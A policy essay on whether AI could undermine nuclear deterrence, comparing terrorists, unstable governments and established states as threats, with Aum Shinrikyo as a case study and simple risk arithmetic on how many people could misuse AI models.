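# AI in the hands of terrorists and unstable governments: the risk to nuclear deterrence

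## Nuclear deterrence and who might attack it with AI

A nuclear deterrent is a nuclear force that a state keeps so that an attacker expects devastating retaliation. Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, China, France, the United Kingdom, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), estimates that these states held 12,187 warheads in January 2026, with Russia and the United States holding almost 86 per cent. About 4,000 warheads were deployed with missiles and aircraft, and 2,100 to 2,200 of those were on high alert.

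Progress in AI has raised the question of whether someone could use it to disable a nuclear deterrent, trigger its use, or cause destruction on the same scale by other means. As of late 2026, AI models can write software, search large bodies of data and complete long tasks with little supervision. Daryl Kimball's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Arms Control Association, 2026) notes that leading technologists warned in July 2026 that AI research could soon be automated. It also describes the American, Chinese and Russian militaries as racing to build AI into their conventional forces and their nuclear command systems, meaning the people, sensors and communications that detect an attack, decide on a response and pass on launch orders. Secrecy makes it hard to know how far this has gone. Kristensen and Korda report a working assumption that AI is used there mostly for support work, such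 as predicting maintenance needs and running training simulators, and not for targeting or launch decisions.

Analysts disagree about whether such a technology would be most dangerous in the hands of a terrorist group or lone attacker, an unstable government, or an established state.

### Why a nuclear state must be able to strike back

To deter a nuclear attack, a state needs nuclear forces that can survive one and retaliate, which is called a second strike. If a state kept all its missiles at one known base, an enemy could destroy them without facing retaliation, so in a crisis it would have a reason to try. The state would know this and have a reason to fire before losing the missiles. The ability to launch a second strike removes both temptations. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House director for technology and national security, told 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, that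 while both sides can still do unacceptable damage after being hit, "a first strike would be suicidal".

Once a state has that ability, a richer rival gains surprisingly little from its wealth. In the same interview, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment put the American economy at about 15 times the size of Russia's. The United States still cannot dictate terms to Russia on matters Russian leaders consider vital, because those leaders can always raise the risk of nuclear war.

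The Cold War name for this situation was mutual assured destruction. In *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (RAND Corporation, 2018), Geist and Lohn stress that it was a condition, not a strategy, and that both superpowers hoped to escape it. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom relates the common view among strategists that this condition arose only by the mid-1960s, when both sides had reasonably secure second-strike capabilities. Before then, American war plans leaned much more towards hitting the Soviet arsenal first in a crisis.

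One of the four main ways states protect their second strike is by hiding warheads on submarines. An attacker has to search tens of millions of square miles of ocean, and water blocks radar. The submarines are also so quiet that, according to 80,000 Hours's guests, nuclear submarines sometimes collide without noticing each other. One submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing just one could ruin the attack. The United Kingdom relies on submarines alone and keeps at least one on patrol at all times.

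Mobile launchers, which are large trucks that carry nuclear missiles, also depend on concealment. Crews park them under netting, under bridges or in tunnels, and move them in short bursts, at night or under cloud. Russia and China use mobile launchers, but the United States does not because Americans would not accept nuclear missiles on their highways.

Silos, by contrast, are in places the enemy knows exactly. A hardened structure protects each missile, and an attacker would have to hit a large number of silos. But one missile can now carry several warheads, each with its own target. Kristensen and Korda point out that a single such missile can threaten up to ten silos, which puts leaders under pressure to launch early in a crisis, before they lose their weapons. Russia and the United States have for decades given this as their reason for keeping missiles on high alert. Bostrom mentions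 that silos can also alarm a rival, because a state with enough of them to guarantee retaliation may also have enough missiles to threaten a first strike.

Bombers are easy targets on the ground, so they have to be in the air before incoming missiles land. For a time the United States kept some flying around the clock. This was very expensive and raised the risk of an accident or an unauthorised attack.

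### Three ways to remove a second strike

Lalwani and Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that a state could undermine a rival's second strike in three ways: by destroying the rival's nuclear forces, cutting them off from their commanders, or intercepting the weapons they launch.

Destroying an enemy's nuclear forces requires a disarming first strike, an attack that eliminates them before the enemy can use them. The attacker must find every submarine, mobile launcher and silo and hit them all at nearly the same time, and it cannot rehearse against the real targets.

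Cutting the forces off means attacking the command system, for example by disabling early warning or blocking launch orders. Nuclear states have prepared for this. British submarine commanders carry a "letter of last resort" from the prime minister, which they open if they conclude that a nuclear strike has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to allow retaliation even after its leaders were dead. Winter-Levy describes it as a machine designed to retaliate automatically, but Oliver Guest, in Rethink Priorities' *Examining pathways through which narrow AI systems might increase the likelihood of nuclear war* (2023), notes that published accounts conflict and prefers one in which soldiers in a bunker made the final decision.

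Interception means missile defence. A missile takes less than 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia or China. In that time the defender has to spot the launch, track perhaps hundreds of objects moving at 20 times the speed of sound, tell warheads from cheap decoys, and hit the warheads. Winter-Levy mentioned American plans for a system that might cost around $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's long-range missiles, but not an arsenal the size of Russia's.

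An attacker could combine these methods. Even if a cyberattack only delayed launch orders, it might give the attacker time to hunt for mobile launchers, and each one the attacker destroyed would leave fewer missiles to intercept.

Theorists and American policymakers have long disagreed about how much of a rival's nuclear arsenal an attacker would need to destroy. Most academic theorists hold that destroying 90 per cent of a large arsenal achieves nothing useful, since the remaining tenth would still devastate the attacker's country. American policy has long been based on "damage limitation", which treats the loss of two cities as very different from the loss of twenty. A government that thinks this way might consider a rival's deterrent badly weakened well before the theorists would.

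Geist and Lohn argue that a system for tracking enemy launchers is destabilising as soon as others believe in it, even if it doesn't work, and that one that nearly works might be more dangerous than one that works.

Specialists disagree on whether AI makes any of this feasible. *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"* (Sanchez, 2026) argues that a threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely in the coming decades, while *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that a large lead in AI could upset the nuclear balance.

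### Disabling a deterrent and provoking its use

An attacker could disable a nuclear deterrent, making the weapons useless to their owner, or provoke the owner into firing them. Discussions of AI and nuclear weapons often fail to distinguish these two very different attacks.

Disabling a nuclear arsenal means defeating nearly all of it at once, while provoking a nuclear war might only require a few leaders to believe for half an hour that an attack is under way. Rethink Priorities lists these as separate routes to nuclear war. To provoke one, a state or a terrorist group might make an early-warning system show missiles that do not exist, hoping to start a catalytic war, which is a war between two nuclear powers that a third party deliberately sets off. Guest's rough guess was that AI short of a transformative breakthrough would make nuclear war around 30 per cent more likely over the next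 30 years than it would otherwise be. Guest attributed about 45 per cent of that increase to weakened second strikes and 20 per cent to leaders acting on worse information, whether or not anyone meant to deceive them. These figures are one researcher's impressions from 2023 and are not based on a model.

The two attacks also suit different aims. Disabling a deterrent helps someone who wants to defeat or coerce its owner and survive, while provoking a launch appeals to someone who wants the destruction itself or expects to escape it.

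A failed attempt to disable a nuclear force can lead to war, because the force's owner sees it as the start of one. Even a conventional attack can raise this danger. In May 2025 India struck Pakistani air and missile bases that Kristensen and Korda assess to have nuclear missions. Both governments took steps to keep the fighting conventional.

Horowitz (2026) argues in the *Texas National Security Review* that the less confidence states have in their second strike, the more likely they are to adopt AI in dangerous ways that let a crisis escalate at machine speed. If so, the mere prospect of a disarming strike could make states easier to provoke.

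### Small actors, unstable governments and established states

A small actor is an individual, terrorist group or cult without the resources of a state. As far as anyone knows, none has ever possessed a nuclear weapon. Bostrom cites two that sought nuclear and biological weapons: Al-Qaeda and Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. He thinks both would probably have used them.

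Such a group has little money compared with a government, and no missiles or army with which to follow up an attack. If it managed to disable a country's deterrent, some other state would gain the military advantage. But the group has a good chance of going unnoticed, since no government can watch everyone all the time. It is also hard to threaten, because although its members can lose their lives, their freedom or their cause, it has no cities for a nuclear power to target.

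A government can become unstable and later recover. The term "unstable government" covers a leader who may ignore the threat of retaliation, a government that may lose control of its weapons, and one that fears imminent overthrow. Some of these governments would have no nuclear weapons, while others might have dozens or more. North Korea's arsenal, the smallest of the nine, has about 60 warheads by Kristensen and Korda's estimate. Unlike any terrorist group, an unstable government can raise taxes, run laboratories and keep its own police away from them, although foreign intelligence services will be watching.

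An unstable government also has a country to lose, but its leader may no longer care. In one scenario from the RAND workshops that Geist and Lohn describe, a collapsing North Korean regime lashed out at South Korea, Japan and China and devastated the region.

Established states have far more of almost everything. SIPRI (2026) estimates that the United States has about 3,700 usable warheads, Russia 4,400 and China 620. Vision IAS's digest of SIPRI's figures, *Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) Yearbook 2026 Released* (2026), puts world military spending in 2025 at $2.9 trillion, including $954 billion by the United States.

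Secrecy is less clear-cut. An established state can classify an entire programme, but rivals would notice if it deployed sensors across the oceans or built a continental missile defence. Winter-Levy warned 80,000 Hours that a state might instead use AI to learn much more from the intelligence it already collects, and its rivals might not notice.

These states have the most to lose from retaliation, and other concerns have sometimes restrained them too. When only the United States had nuclear weapons, it did not use them against the Soviet Union. Its leaders doubted that the public would accept such an attack, and they did not want to be the aggressor in a new war. It is unclear how reliable this precedent is, because American war plans in the following years leaned toward pre-emption.

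### "Easy nukes" and "safe first strike"

Two imaginary cases in Bostrom's paper help to compare these actors, though neither is about AI. Bostrom wanted to know what kinds of invention could devastate civilisation by default. He defined devastation as the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output lasting more than a decade.

Bostrom's "Easy nukes" begins in 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very difficult and expensive to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if household materials had been enough. He answers that many cities would be lost, because in any large population a few people would use such a bomb, out of hatred, delusion, revenge, greed or curiosity. He calls people who would destroy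 civilisation even if they would lose a great deal themselves the "apocalyptic residual".

How easy a weapon must be to make before it threatens civilisation depends on how much harm one use does. If five semi-skilled people could build one bulky, low-yield nuclear device in a year, most cities would probably survive, but if they could instead make a pathogen that kills billions from a single release, civilisation would probably last only a few years.

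In the "safe first strike" scenario, only large, advanced states can build nuclear weapons, as in real life, but no state can protect its ability to strike back. Submarines are easy to track, a nuclear explosion destroys other nuclear weapons over a much wider area, and nobody can reliably detect a launch in time to respond. The state that strikes first destroys the other and is left relatively unharmed, or at least expects to be. This can end in war even if neither government is cruel or reckless, because each has reason to fear that the other will strike first and knows that the other has the same fear.

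The expected number of attackers is roughly the number of actors able to attack multiplied by the share willing to do so. If one in a million is willing and a hundred million people have the means, there would be about a hundred attackers. If only nine governments have the means, the expected number is close to zero. "Easy nukes" is dangerous because it increases the number of actors able to attack. "Safe first strike" leaves that number small but makes those actors more willing, because it gives ordinary, self-interested leaders a motive to attack.

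AI could in principle create either of Bostrom's two cases. A model that let anyone with a laptop cause mass death would resemble the first. A system that located every enemy submarine would resemble the second, "safe first strike", and would give the enemy a motive to strike first. Unstable governments do not fit neatly into either case. They are few, like the states in "safe first strike", but Bostrom's description of human motives covers states as well as individuals, and a ruler who expects to be overthrown within days may be willing to strike first even if it is not safe.

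## The case that terrorists and lone attackers are the main danger

In April 2000 Bill Joy, chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in *Wired*. Dixon (2000), in *Manifest Technology*, summarised Joy's warning that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology could make humans an endangered species. Joy was partly worried about what he called "a surprising and terrible empowerment of extreme individuals". Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and secret information, and chemical and biological weapons had usually required large programmes. Joy thought the new technologies would need no large facilities or rare materials, so small groups or even individuals could use them to do enormous harm.

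Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, read Joy's article when it came out. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, he rejected Joy's proposal to give up whole fields of research but reworked the article's warning to focus on AI.

### Ability and motive

Mass destruction takes both ability and motive, and Amodei argues that few people have had both. Someone who could release a plague today probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, self-discipline and a promising career to lose. Such a person seldom wants to kill thousands of strangers. A disturbed loner may want to, and may manage a school shooting, but cannot make a pathogen. An AI model that coached the loner step by step for weeks or months would supply the missing skill, raising the risk of an attack even if virologists' motives stayed the same.

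If the people who gain the skill through AI are also more willing to kill, the number of attackers will grow faster than the number of capable people. To use invented numbers, suppose 10,000 people have the skill and one in a million of them would use it to kill. The expected number of attackers is 0.01. Now suppose AI gives the same skill to 100 million people, of whom one in 100,000 would use it. The expected number of attackers is now 1,000, which is 100,000 times as many, although the number of capable people has grown only 10,000 times.

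Amodei's rule that ability and motive tend not to go together has exceptions. Theodore Kaczynski, the mathematician known as the Unabomber, evaded the FBI for nearly 20 years, and the biodefence researcher Bruce Ivins seems to have been behind the 2001 anthrax attacks. Many terrorists are also fairly well educated, which seems to count against the rule. Amodei replies that if only skilled people can carry out a serious attack, then those who succeed will be skilled, whatever most would-be killers are like. That is a fair answer about attackers who succeeded, but it does less to explain the educated recruits who never did.

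*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes a similar case from a national security perspective. It says AI could let terrorists carry out attacks once possible only for states, and it concentrates on biological weapons and on cyberattacks against power and water systems. In both areas, it argues, the attacker has the advantage. A pathogen multiplies while doctors are still looking for a treatment. Utilities often run old software that nobody has patched for years, and an attacker needs to find only one flaw in it. The paper accepts that frequently updated software, such as a web browser, is much harder to attack. Amodei is less worried about cyberattacks because they are less likely to kill people and defenders have some hope of keeping up.

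*Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025), testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, lists "empowered nonexperts" as the third of the five problems. Mitre, who works at the RAND Corporation, warned that an advanced model might serve as a "malicious mentor", explaining to a beginner the particular steps towards a dangerous weapon. He added that knowing how to build a weapon of mass destruction is different from building one, but he also thinks the practical obstacles are shrinking, partly because AI agents may soon do some of the work. As an example of a weak obstacle, Amodei notes that when researchers at MIT ordered genetic material containing the sequence of the 1918 influenza virus, 36 of 38 suppliers fulfilled the order.

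Most of this evidence is about biology, so it supports only limited conclusions about nuclear weapons. Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023), in *Existential Terrorism*, conclude that biological weapons are the only existing weapons with which terrorists could even plausibly threaten humanity on their own. To do it with nuclear weapons, terrorists would have to take over a state's arsenal or manipulate states into using theirs. The case for worrying most about small actors is therefore much stronger if the concern is that they could cause destruction on a nuclear scale by other means than if it is that they could disable a nuclear deterrent.

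Amodei's general explanation for the difference is that seizing power requires an actor to become stronger than everyone else, which favours those who are already strong. Destruction requires only an attack that is harder to stop than to carry out. When such attacks are possible, the defender's problem is the number of possible attackers, most of whom will be small. Amodei therefore fears that small actors will cause destruction and that large ones will seize power, and says the threat from large actors probably deserves substantially more worry.

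### Who would want mass destruction

Kallenborn and Ackerman, like Bostrom, reason from the size of the population. Among roughly eight billion people, they argue, at least a handful will almost certainly want to exterminate humanity. They quote the astronomer Martin Rees, who imagined "millions of independent fingers" on the button of a doomsday machine, so that one irrational act or one mistake would be enough to set it off.

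Kallenborn and Ackerman find some comfort in the fact that an attack on this scale has so far been much easier for a group than for an individual, because few ideologies could bring several people to agree on ending the world. Some religious sects and cults believe that a corrupt world must perish before a better one can begin, though most of them wait for this to happen rather than try to cause it. Some extreme environmentalists regard humanity as a disease of the planet. A group called RISE planned to kill everyone except a small band of enlightened revolutionaries, who would then repopulate the Earth. A form of utilitarianism concerned only with reducing suffering could also seem to justify painlessly ending all life, but Kallenborn and Ackerman know of no violent group that has adopted it.

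AI could take away some of this comfort. If a model can do the work of a chemist, an engineer and a planner, someone planning an attack would not need to recruit them. There would then be no accomplices who might lose heart and go to the police.

### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo had the most extensive biological weapons programme yet discovered outside a government, according to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*. The cult grew out of a yoga studio that Chizuo Matsumoto, who later took the name Shoko Asahara, opened in Tokyo in the mid-1980s. Asahara first taught that he and his followers could avert a coming apocalypse, then that only they would survive it, and finally that they should bring it about. The turning point seems to have been the 1990 parliamentary election, in which the cult spent millions of dollars and won hardly any votes. By then its members had murdered a follower who wanted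 to leave, and had also killed a lawyer who opposed the cult, along with his wife and baby son.

The staff report in the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995) put Aum Shinrikyo's assets at more than $1 billion and its membership at 40,000 to 60,000, most of them in Russia. The group deliberately recruited scientists, and ABC News' *30 years after deadly Tokyo subway gassing* describes Asahara's closest aides as doctors, lawyers and scientists from Japan's top universities. The group pursued almost anything that might kill on a large scale. Members bought land in Australia in the hope of mining uranium for nuclear weapons, acquired a Soviet military helicopter, and went to Serbia to search the inventor Nikola Tesla's papers for a machine that could cause earthquakes.

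Aum Shinrikyo's biological weapons failed completely. In 1990 members drove around spraying what they took to be botulinum toxin near two American naval bases, Narita airport and the Japanese parliament, but nobody fell ill. In 1993 they tried anthrax, which also failed, though neighbours complained about the smell. Bleek thinks the cult most likely never had a dangerous strain of either organism, and that its other mistakes would probably have made the attacks fail even with a better strain. Asahara, the cult's leader, concluded that the Americans had exaggerated the danger of bioterrorism to trick groups like his into wasting their time.

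The programme's head, Seiichi Endo, had done doctoral research in virology but had little practical experience with bacteria. (Amodei mistakenly calls Endo the cult's leader; the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations lists him as its top biologist.) Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary who led a study based on interviews with imprisoned members, thought this gap mattered a great deal. "You need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab," he said, as reported in CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). Chemical weapons depend less on such experience, and the cult succeeded with them. In June 1994 members released the nerve agent sarin in the city of Matsumoto to attack judges who were about to rule on a land dispute, and killed eight people. By the end of that year, according to *Other Violent Incidents* from Japan's Ministry of Justice, they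 had nearly completed a plant for making sarin to commit mass murder.

On 20 March 1995, five members of Aum Shinrikyo released sarin in five train cars on the Tokyo subway during the morning rush. The attack killed 14 people and injured more than 6,000. Sources give different death tolls, mainly because they counted at different times. Sopko and Edelman (1995), introducing the Senate staff's report that October, gave 12. The Japan Times (2020) reports that 13 victims had died by the end of 1996 and that a fourteenth, Sachiko Asakawa, died in March 2020 after 25 years with severe brain damage.

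Both sceptics and people worried about bioterrorism cite Aum Shinrikyo's failed biological weapons program as evidence. Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, took the failure as a sign that mass-casualty bioterrorism is much harder than many people had alleged, since a rich, determined and well-staffed group could not manage it. Hendrycks and his co-authors reply, in effect, that the cult lacked only expertise, and that a similar group with AI could do far more damage.

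The second reading depends on what Aum lacked. If it lacked knowledge, a patient adviser could have helped. But the cult also tested its supposed toxin on mice, saw no effect, and sprayed it over Tokyo anyway. One member fell into a production tank, nearly drowned, and showed no sign of poisoning. The leaders already had evidence that the product was harmless, and people who ignore such evidence may ignore an AI model too. Bleek's view is between the two readings. He attributes the failures as much to bungling as to the difficulty of the task, and warns that a later group may be less inept.

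The cult also had an office in New York and bought equipment in several countries, yet the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that no American law enforcement or intelligence agency had considered it dangerous before the subway attack. The Los Angeles Times article *Tokyo Cult a Threat to U.S., Panel Told* reports that a Senate investigator cited Japanese sources who believed the cult might have tried to start a war between the United States and Japan in late 1995.

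### Why retaliation does not deter some attackers

A would-be attacker's expected loss from punishment is the chance that the victim will identify and punish them, multiplied by the extra loss the punishment would bring. Both are very high for a government thinking of launching missiles at a nuclear power, but for some small actors one of the two is close to zero.

People who want to die lose nothing by being killed, and those who believe that death leads to a better existence may even see it as a gain. Asahara taught that death could elevate people's spirits, and made killing into a virtue. Pentti Linkola, a Finnish environmental activist whom Kallenborn and Ackerman quote, said he would sacrifice himself without hesitation if it meant millions of people would die.

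Other attackers may want to live but expect to avoid being identified, as Kaczynski did for nearly two decades without AI. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect AI-assisted cyberattacks to be harder to trace, which would tempt people who would never attack under their own name. The difficulty of tracing attacks could also lead a government to blame the wrong country.

A threat can also fail when the attacker expects to be punished anyway, as happened in Tokyo. From January 1995 the Japanese press reported links between Aum and various crimes, and the cult's leaders came to expect a police raid. According to the Japanese Ministry of Justice's *Tokyo Subway Sarin Gas Attacks*, Asahara ordered the attack to prevent the raid. He saw nothing to gain by holding back. The police raided the cult's headquarters two days after the attack.

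But threats can still deter many terrorists, who have political aims and supporters they do not want to lose. Ordinary policing slowed down even Aum, which feared the police for years, though no threat of retaliation could have stopped it for good. When officers arrested three of its leaders for land fraud in 1990, the cult expected a raid and dismantled its chemical and biological facilities. It did not restart the biological work until 1992. It also avoided ordering bacteria from legitimate collections because it feared that someone would trace them, and this may have kept it from making a working weapon.

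### The arithmetic of many actors

If nobody can deter the most determined attackers, the risk depends heavily on how many people have the means to attack. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a million people have access to an AI model that could help them cause a catastrophe, and that each has a one in ten million chance per year of carrying out a successful attack. Each person then has a 0.9999999 chance of not succeeding in a given year. If they act independently, the chance that none of them succeeds is 0.9999999 to the power of one million, or about 0.905. The chance of at least one successful attack is therefore about 9.5 per cent in one year and about 39 per cent over five years.

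Almost every one of these people is harmless, and the risk is still alarming. This is the intuition behind Bostrom's "easy nukes", and it gives the case for worrying about small actors much of its force. But the result depends heavily on the guess about each person:

| Yearly chance per person | Expected attacks per year | Chance of at least one in a year | Chance of at least one in five years |
|---|---|---|---|
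| 1 in 1 million | 1 | 63% | 99% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.1 | 9.5% | 39% |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.01 | 1.0% | 4.9% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.001 | 0.1% | 0.5% |

Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth, because the chance per person is a product of three guesses. It comes to one in ten million, for example, if one person in 10,000 would like to cause a catastrophe, one in ten of those makes a serious attempt in a given year, and one attempt in a hundred works. Since such a catastrophe has never happened, each guess could easily be wrong by a factor of three. If all three are three times too high, the yearly risk falls from 9.5 per cent to about 0.4 per cent, and if all three are three times too low, it rises to about 93 per cent.

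The arithmetic also does not show whether small actors are more dangerous than states. Nine nuclear-armed governments would produce the same 9.5 per cent risk if each had about a 1.1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe each year. That is more than 100,000 times the chance assumed for each individual, but a government also has far greater means.

The assumption of independence matters nearly as much as the rate. A million people using the same AI model also rely on the same safeguards, so one way of bypassing them could work for everyone at once. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that the safeguards hold and nobody succeeds, and a 10 per cent chance that they fail for good and each person's yearly chance of success becomes one in a million. The average yearly chance per person is still one in ten million, but the risk of at least one attack is about 6 per cent in the first year and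 10 per cent over five years, compared with 9.5 and 39 per cent under independence. If the safeguards do fail, however, the world should expect about one attack every year.

Attackers also imitate one another. Amodei notes that serial killing was common in the 1970s and 1980s and that mass shootings became more common later, with no change in technology to explain the shift. Murderers seem to have copied whatever was notorious at the time. A first successful biological attack could therefore inspire others, which the simple calculation would treat as unrelated. It could equally lead governments to restrict access within days, which might prevent later attempts.

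### Patience and the wish to kill

Amodei says he has rarely seen anyone raise what he considers the best objection he has met, that the people AI helped most might not be interested in mass killing even if it came within everyone's reach. These people, who now lack the skill, are mostly disturbed individuals whose behaviour is hard to predict. A biological attack could infect the attacker, is hard to aim at particular people, and has little in common with the military fantasies that attract many violent people. It might also take months of careful work, even with step-by-step help from a model, and most disturbed people lack that patience.

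Amodei accepts that this might protect us, but calls it "very flimsy protection to rely on". Motives can change for any reason or none, and he notes that people have already used AI models in attacks, though not biological ones. Ideological terrorists can be very patient, as the hijackers of 11 September 2001 were. Advances in biology may also make it possible to target people of a particular ancestry, which would give some killers a motive they do not have today. Amodei thinks an attack is unlikely as soon as one becomes widely possible, but over several years and millions of people, he sees a serious risk of a major attack with casualties in the millions or more.

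Aum's history supports Amodei's point about patience. The cult kept working on weapons for about five years, even though most of them failed. But Aum was a disciplined organisation whose members obeyed their leader, so its history is weak evidence of how long a lonely and unstable person would persist. Amodei is right that the motive "only has to materialize once", but we cannot infer from that how long it is likely to take.

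The calculation can also account for the objection by using a lower chance per person. If impatience and lack of interest rule out nine of every ten would-be attackers, the yearly risk in the invented example falls from 9.5 per cent to about 1 per cent. If a successful attack would kill a million people, a 1 per cent yearly risk amounts to an average of about 10,000 deaths a year, roughly 700 times the death toll of the Tokyo subway attack.

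## The case that established states are the greater danger

Amodei fears terrorists with AI, but he thinks we should worry "likely substantially more so" about the use of AI to seize power. Established states are the main danger here because a government with a large lead in AI also has the soldiers, police and missiles to exploit that lead and keep what it seizes.

### Amodei's ranking of actors

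Amodei worries partly about power within a country. Dictators have always needed people to carry out their orders, and some of those people will refuse to do terrible things. Automated weapons and surveillance would remove that limit. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) makes a similar point about coups and uprisings. A dictator today depends on supporters who may desert, and an automated army would end that dependence.

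He also worries about the balance of power between countries. He imagines 50 million AI workers, each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, running in data centres that belong to one country's military. If no other country had anything similar, he thinks a conflict would resemble a war between humans and mice. That country might also pull further ahead, because each generation of AI can help to build the next.

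Amodei ranks the actors that concern him by their access to AI, their political power and their history of repression. The Chinese Communist Party comes first because China is second only to the United States in AI and its autocratic government already runs a high-tech surveillance state. Democracies with strong AI industries come second. Amodei wants them to have AI weapons to resist autocracies, but these weapons need so few operators that a government could get around the safeguards that normally keep an army from turning on its own citizens. Non-democratic countries that host large data centres but do not build leading models come third, because they could seize the data centres and run other people's AI on them. AI companies come last because, although they have the models and the expertise, they lack the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state. Amodei, who heads an AI company, admits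 that it is awkward for him to include them.

Amodei ranks actors by how likely they are to seize power. A ranking by the threat to nuclear deterrents would look different. The United States has the leading AI companies and a very large military, so Chinese and Russian planners have good reason to fear it most, whatever its form of government. Amodei's wish for democracies to stay ahead also suits his own company, which is American and has Chinese competitors. That doesn't make him wrong, but governments in Beijing and Moscow are unlikely to find an American lead reassuring.

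### Subnuclear dominance and strategic monopoly

Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two levels of advantage that a state might gain from AI. With "subnuclear dominance", it could defeat or intimidate rivals in most contests but not overcome their nuclear deterrents. They give as examples advanced drones and a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's critical infrastructure. A "strategic monopoly" would also defeat those deterrents, so one state could impose its will on all the others. Sensors that revealed every submarine might create such a monopoly, as might a missile defence that stopped any retaliation.

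In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon compares war between great powers before 1945 to a wrestling match, because the bigger and stronger side usually won. He says a confrontation between nuclear powers is more like an auction. Each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more can win even if it is much weaker.

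Subnuclear dominance would make the stronger state stronger still, but confrontations would still depend on each side's willingness to risk nuclear war. Under a strategic monopoly, strength would again decide them, and the monopolist's advantages in money, population and conventional forces would count in full.

In practice, subnuclear dominance might be enough to take over a nuclear-armed country. Amodei doubts that a democracy would use nuclear weapons against an invading swarm of drones, even one that might conquer it. An attacker who shared that doubt might invade despite the threat of nuclear retaliation. He also suggests that a state could take over another country through surveillance and propaganda alone, so gradually that the target's leaders never saw a moment when a nuclear response made sense.

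The first of Mitre's five problems is the sudden appearance of a "wonder weapon" that gives a decisive advantage to whoever has it first. His example is an AI system so good at finding flaws in an enemy's computer defences that its owner could make a "splendid first cyber strike", leaving the enemy unable to strike back by cyber means. The enemy would still have its nuclear missiles, so this weapon would give only subnuclear dominance unless the attack also reached the missiles' control systems. Mitre also told senators that, historically, adopting a military technology well has mattered more than inventing it first. This favours states with large, competent armed forces over terrorists. In a video version of his testimony, he urged the American government to look for possible routes to a wonder weapon. This is sensible advice for any one government, but a rival that learned of the search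 would have reason to be alarmed.

A strategic monopoly may also require a very long lead. Many advocates of a race expect the winner to dominate once it has artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at almost any mental task. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question this in *Against racing to AGI* (2025). They argue that if AI improves in many steps, a state at step 30 might dominate one at step 15 but not one at step 29. They also think AI companies cannot yet stop a capable government from stealing their models, so rivals could use theft to stay close behind.

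### Who could exploit a disabled deterrent

Suppose a terrorist group uses AI to leave a nuclear power unable to launch its missiles for two days. Nobody has died, no territory has changed hands, and the missiles are still in their silos and submarines. The group has created an opportunity to attack, but someone would have to carry out the attack within those two days.

An attacker would also have to act quickly. Fearon expects damage to a command system to be temporary, so anyone who wanted to remove the nuclear threat for good would have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before engineers repaired the system. Terrorists lack the missiles, aircraft or troops needed to do this in time, but a hostile state may have all of them.

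A state that disabled a rival's nuclear deterrent might not need to fire. It could demand a disputed province or the withdrawal of an army, and threaten to attack while the rival was unable to retaliate. The threat would be credible because the state had the forces to carry it out. Terrorists would lack such forces, so if they made the same demand, the victim's leaders could refuse and wait for the deterrent to be repaired. The terrorists might extort some money, but disabling a deterrent would be worth far more to a state.

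A group could still do great harm by acting for a state, or by giving one an opening to attack. But if the state knew the plan in advance and had its forces ready, the attack would really be the state's, carried out through a proxy. If the state did not know, it would have only two days to discover that its rival was defenceless, believe it, and decide on war, and it might well suspect a trap.

The argument applies only to disabling a deterrent. A group that releases a pathogen doesn't need an army to follow up, and a group that wants a nuclear war would do better to provoke a launch than to prevent one. The argument also assumes that someone can disable a nuclear force. Fearon thinks AI is unlikely to make a disarming strike reliable, and partly for that reason he worries more about terrorists with biological and chemical weapons than about a state with a wonder weapon. Anyone who agrees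 that such a strike is unlikely to be reliable has much less reason, on this argument, to fear states more than terrorists.

### Deaths caused by states and by terrorists

States have killed far more people than terrorists have. The political scientist Rudolph Rummel estimated in *Death by Government* (1994) that governments murdered about 169 million people between 1900 and 1987, not counting those killed in battle. He attributed about 118 million of these deaths to the Soviet Union, communist China and Nazi Germany. The University of Maryland's Global Terrorism Database records a little over 400,000 deaths in terrorist attacks between 1970 and 2017, including those of attackers.

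The periods differ, so yearly averages are easier to compare. Rummel's figure averages about 1.9 million deaths a year, more than 200 times the database's average of just under 9,000. Some historians consider Rummel's estimates much too high, but even if his total were halved, the yearly average would still be more than 100 times the database's.

The gap is also large for single attacks. The hijackers killed 2,977 people on 11 September 2001, according to the National September 11 Memorial and Museum. Estimates of the deaths from the US atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki range from about 110,000 to 210,000, according to the historian Alex Wellerstein's *Counting the Dead at Hiroshima and Nagasaki* (2020). Even the low estimate is more than 35 times the September 11 toll.

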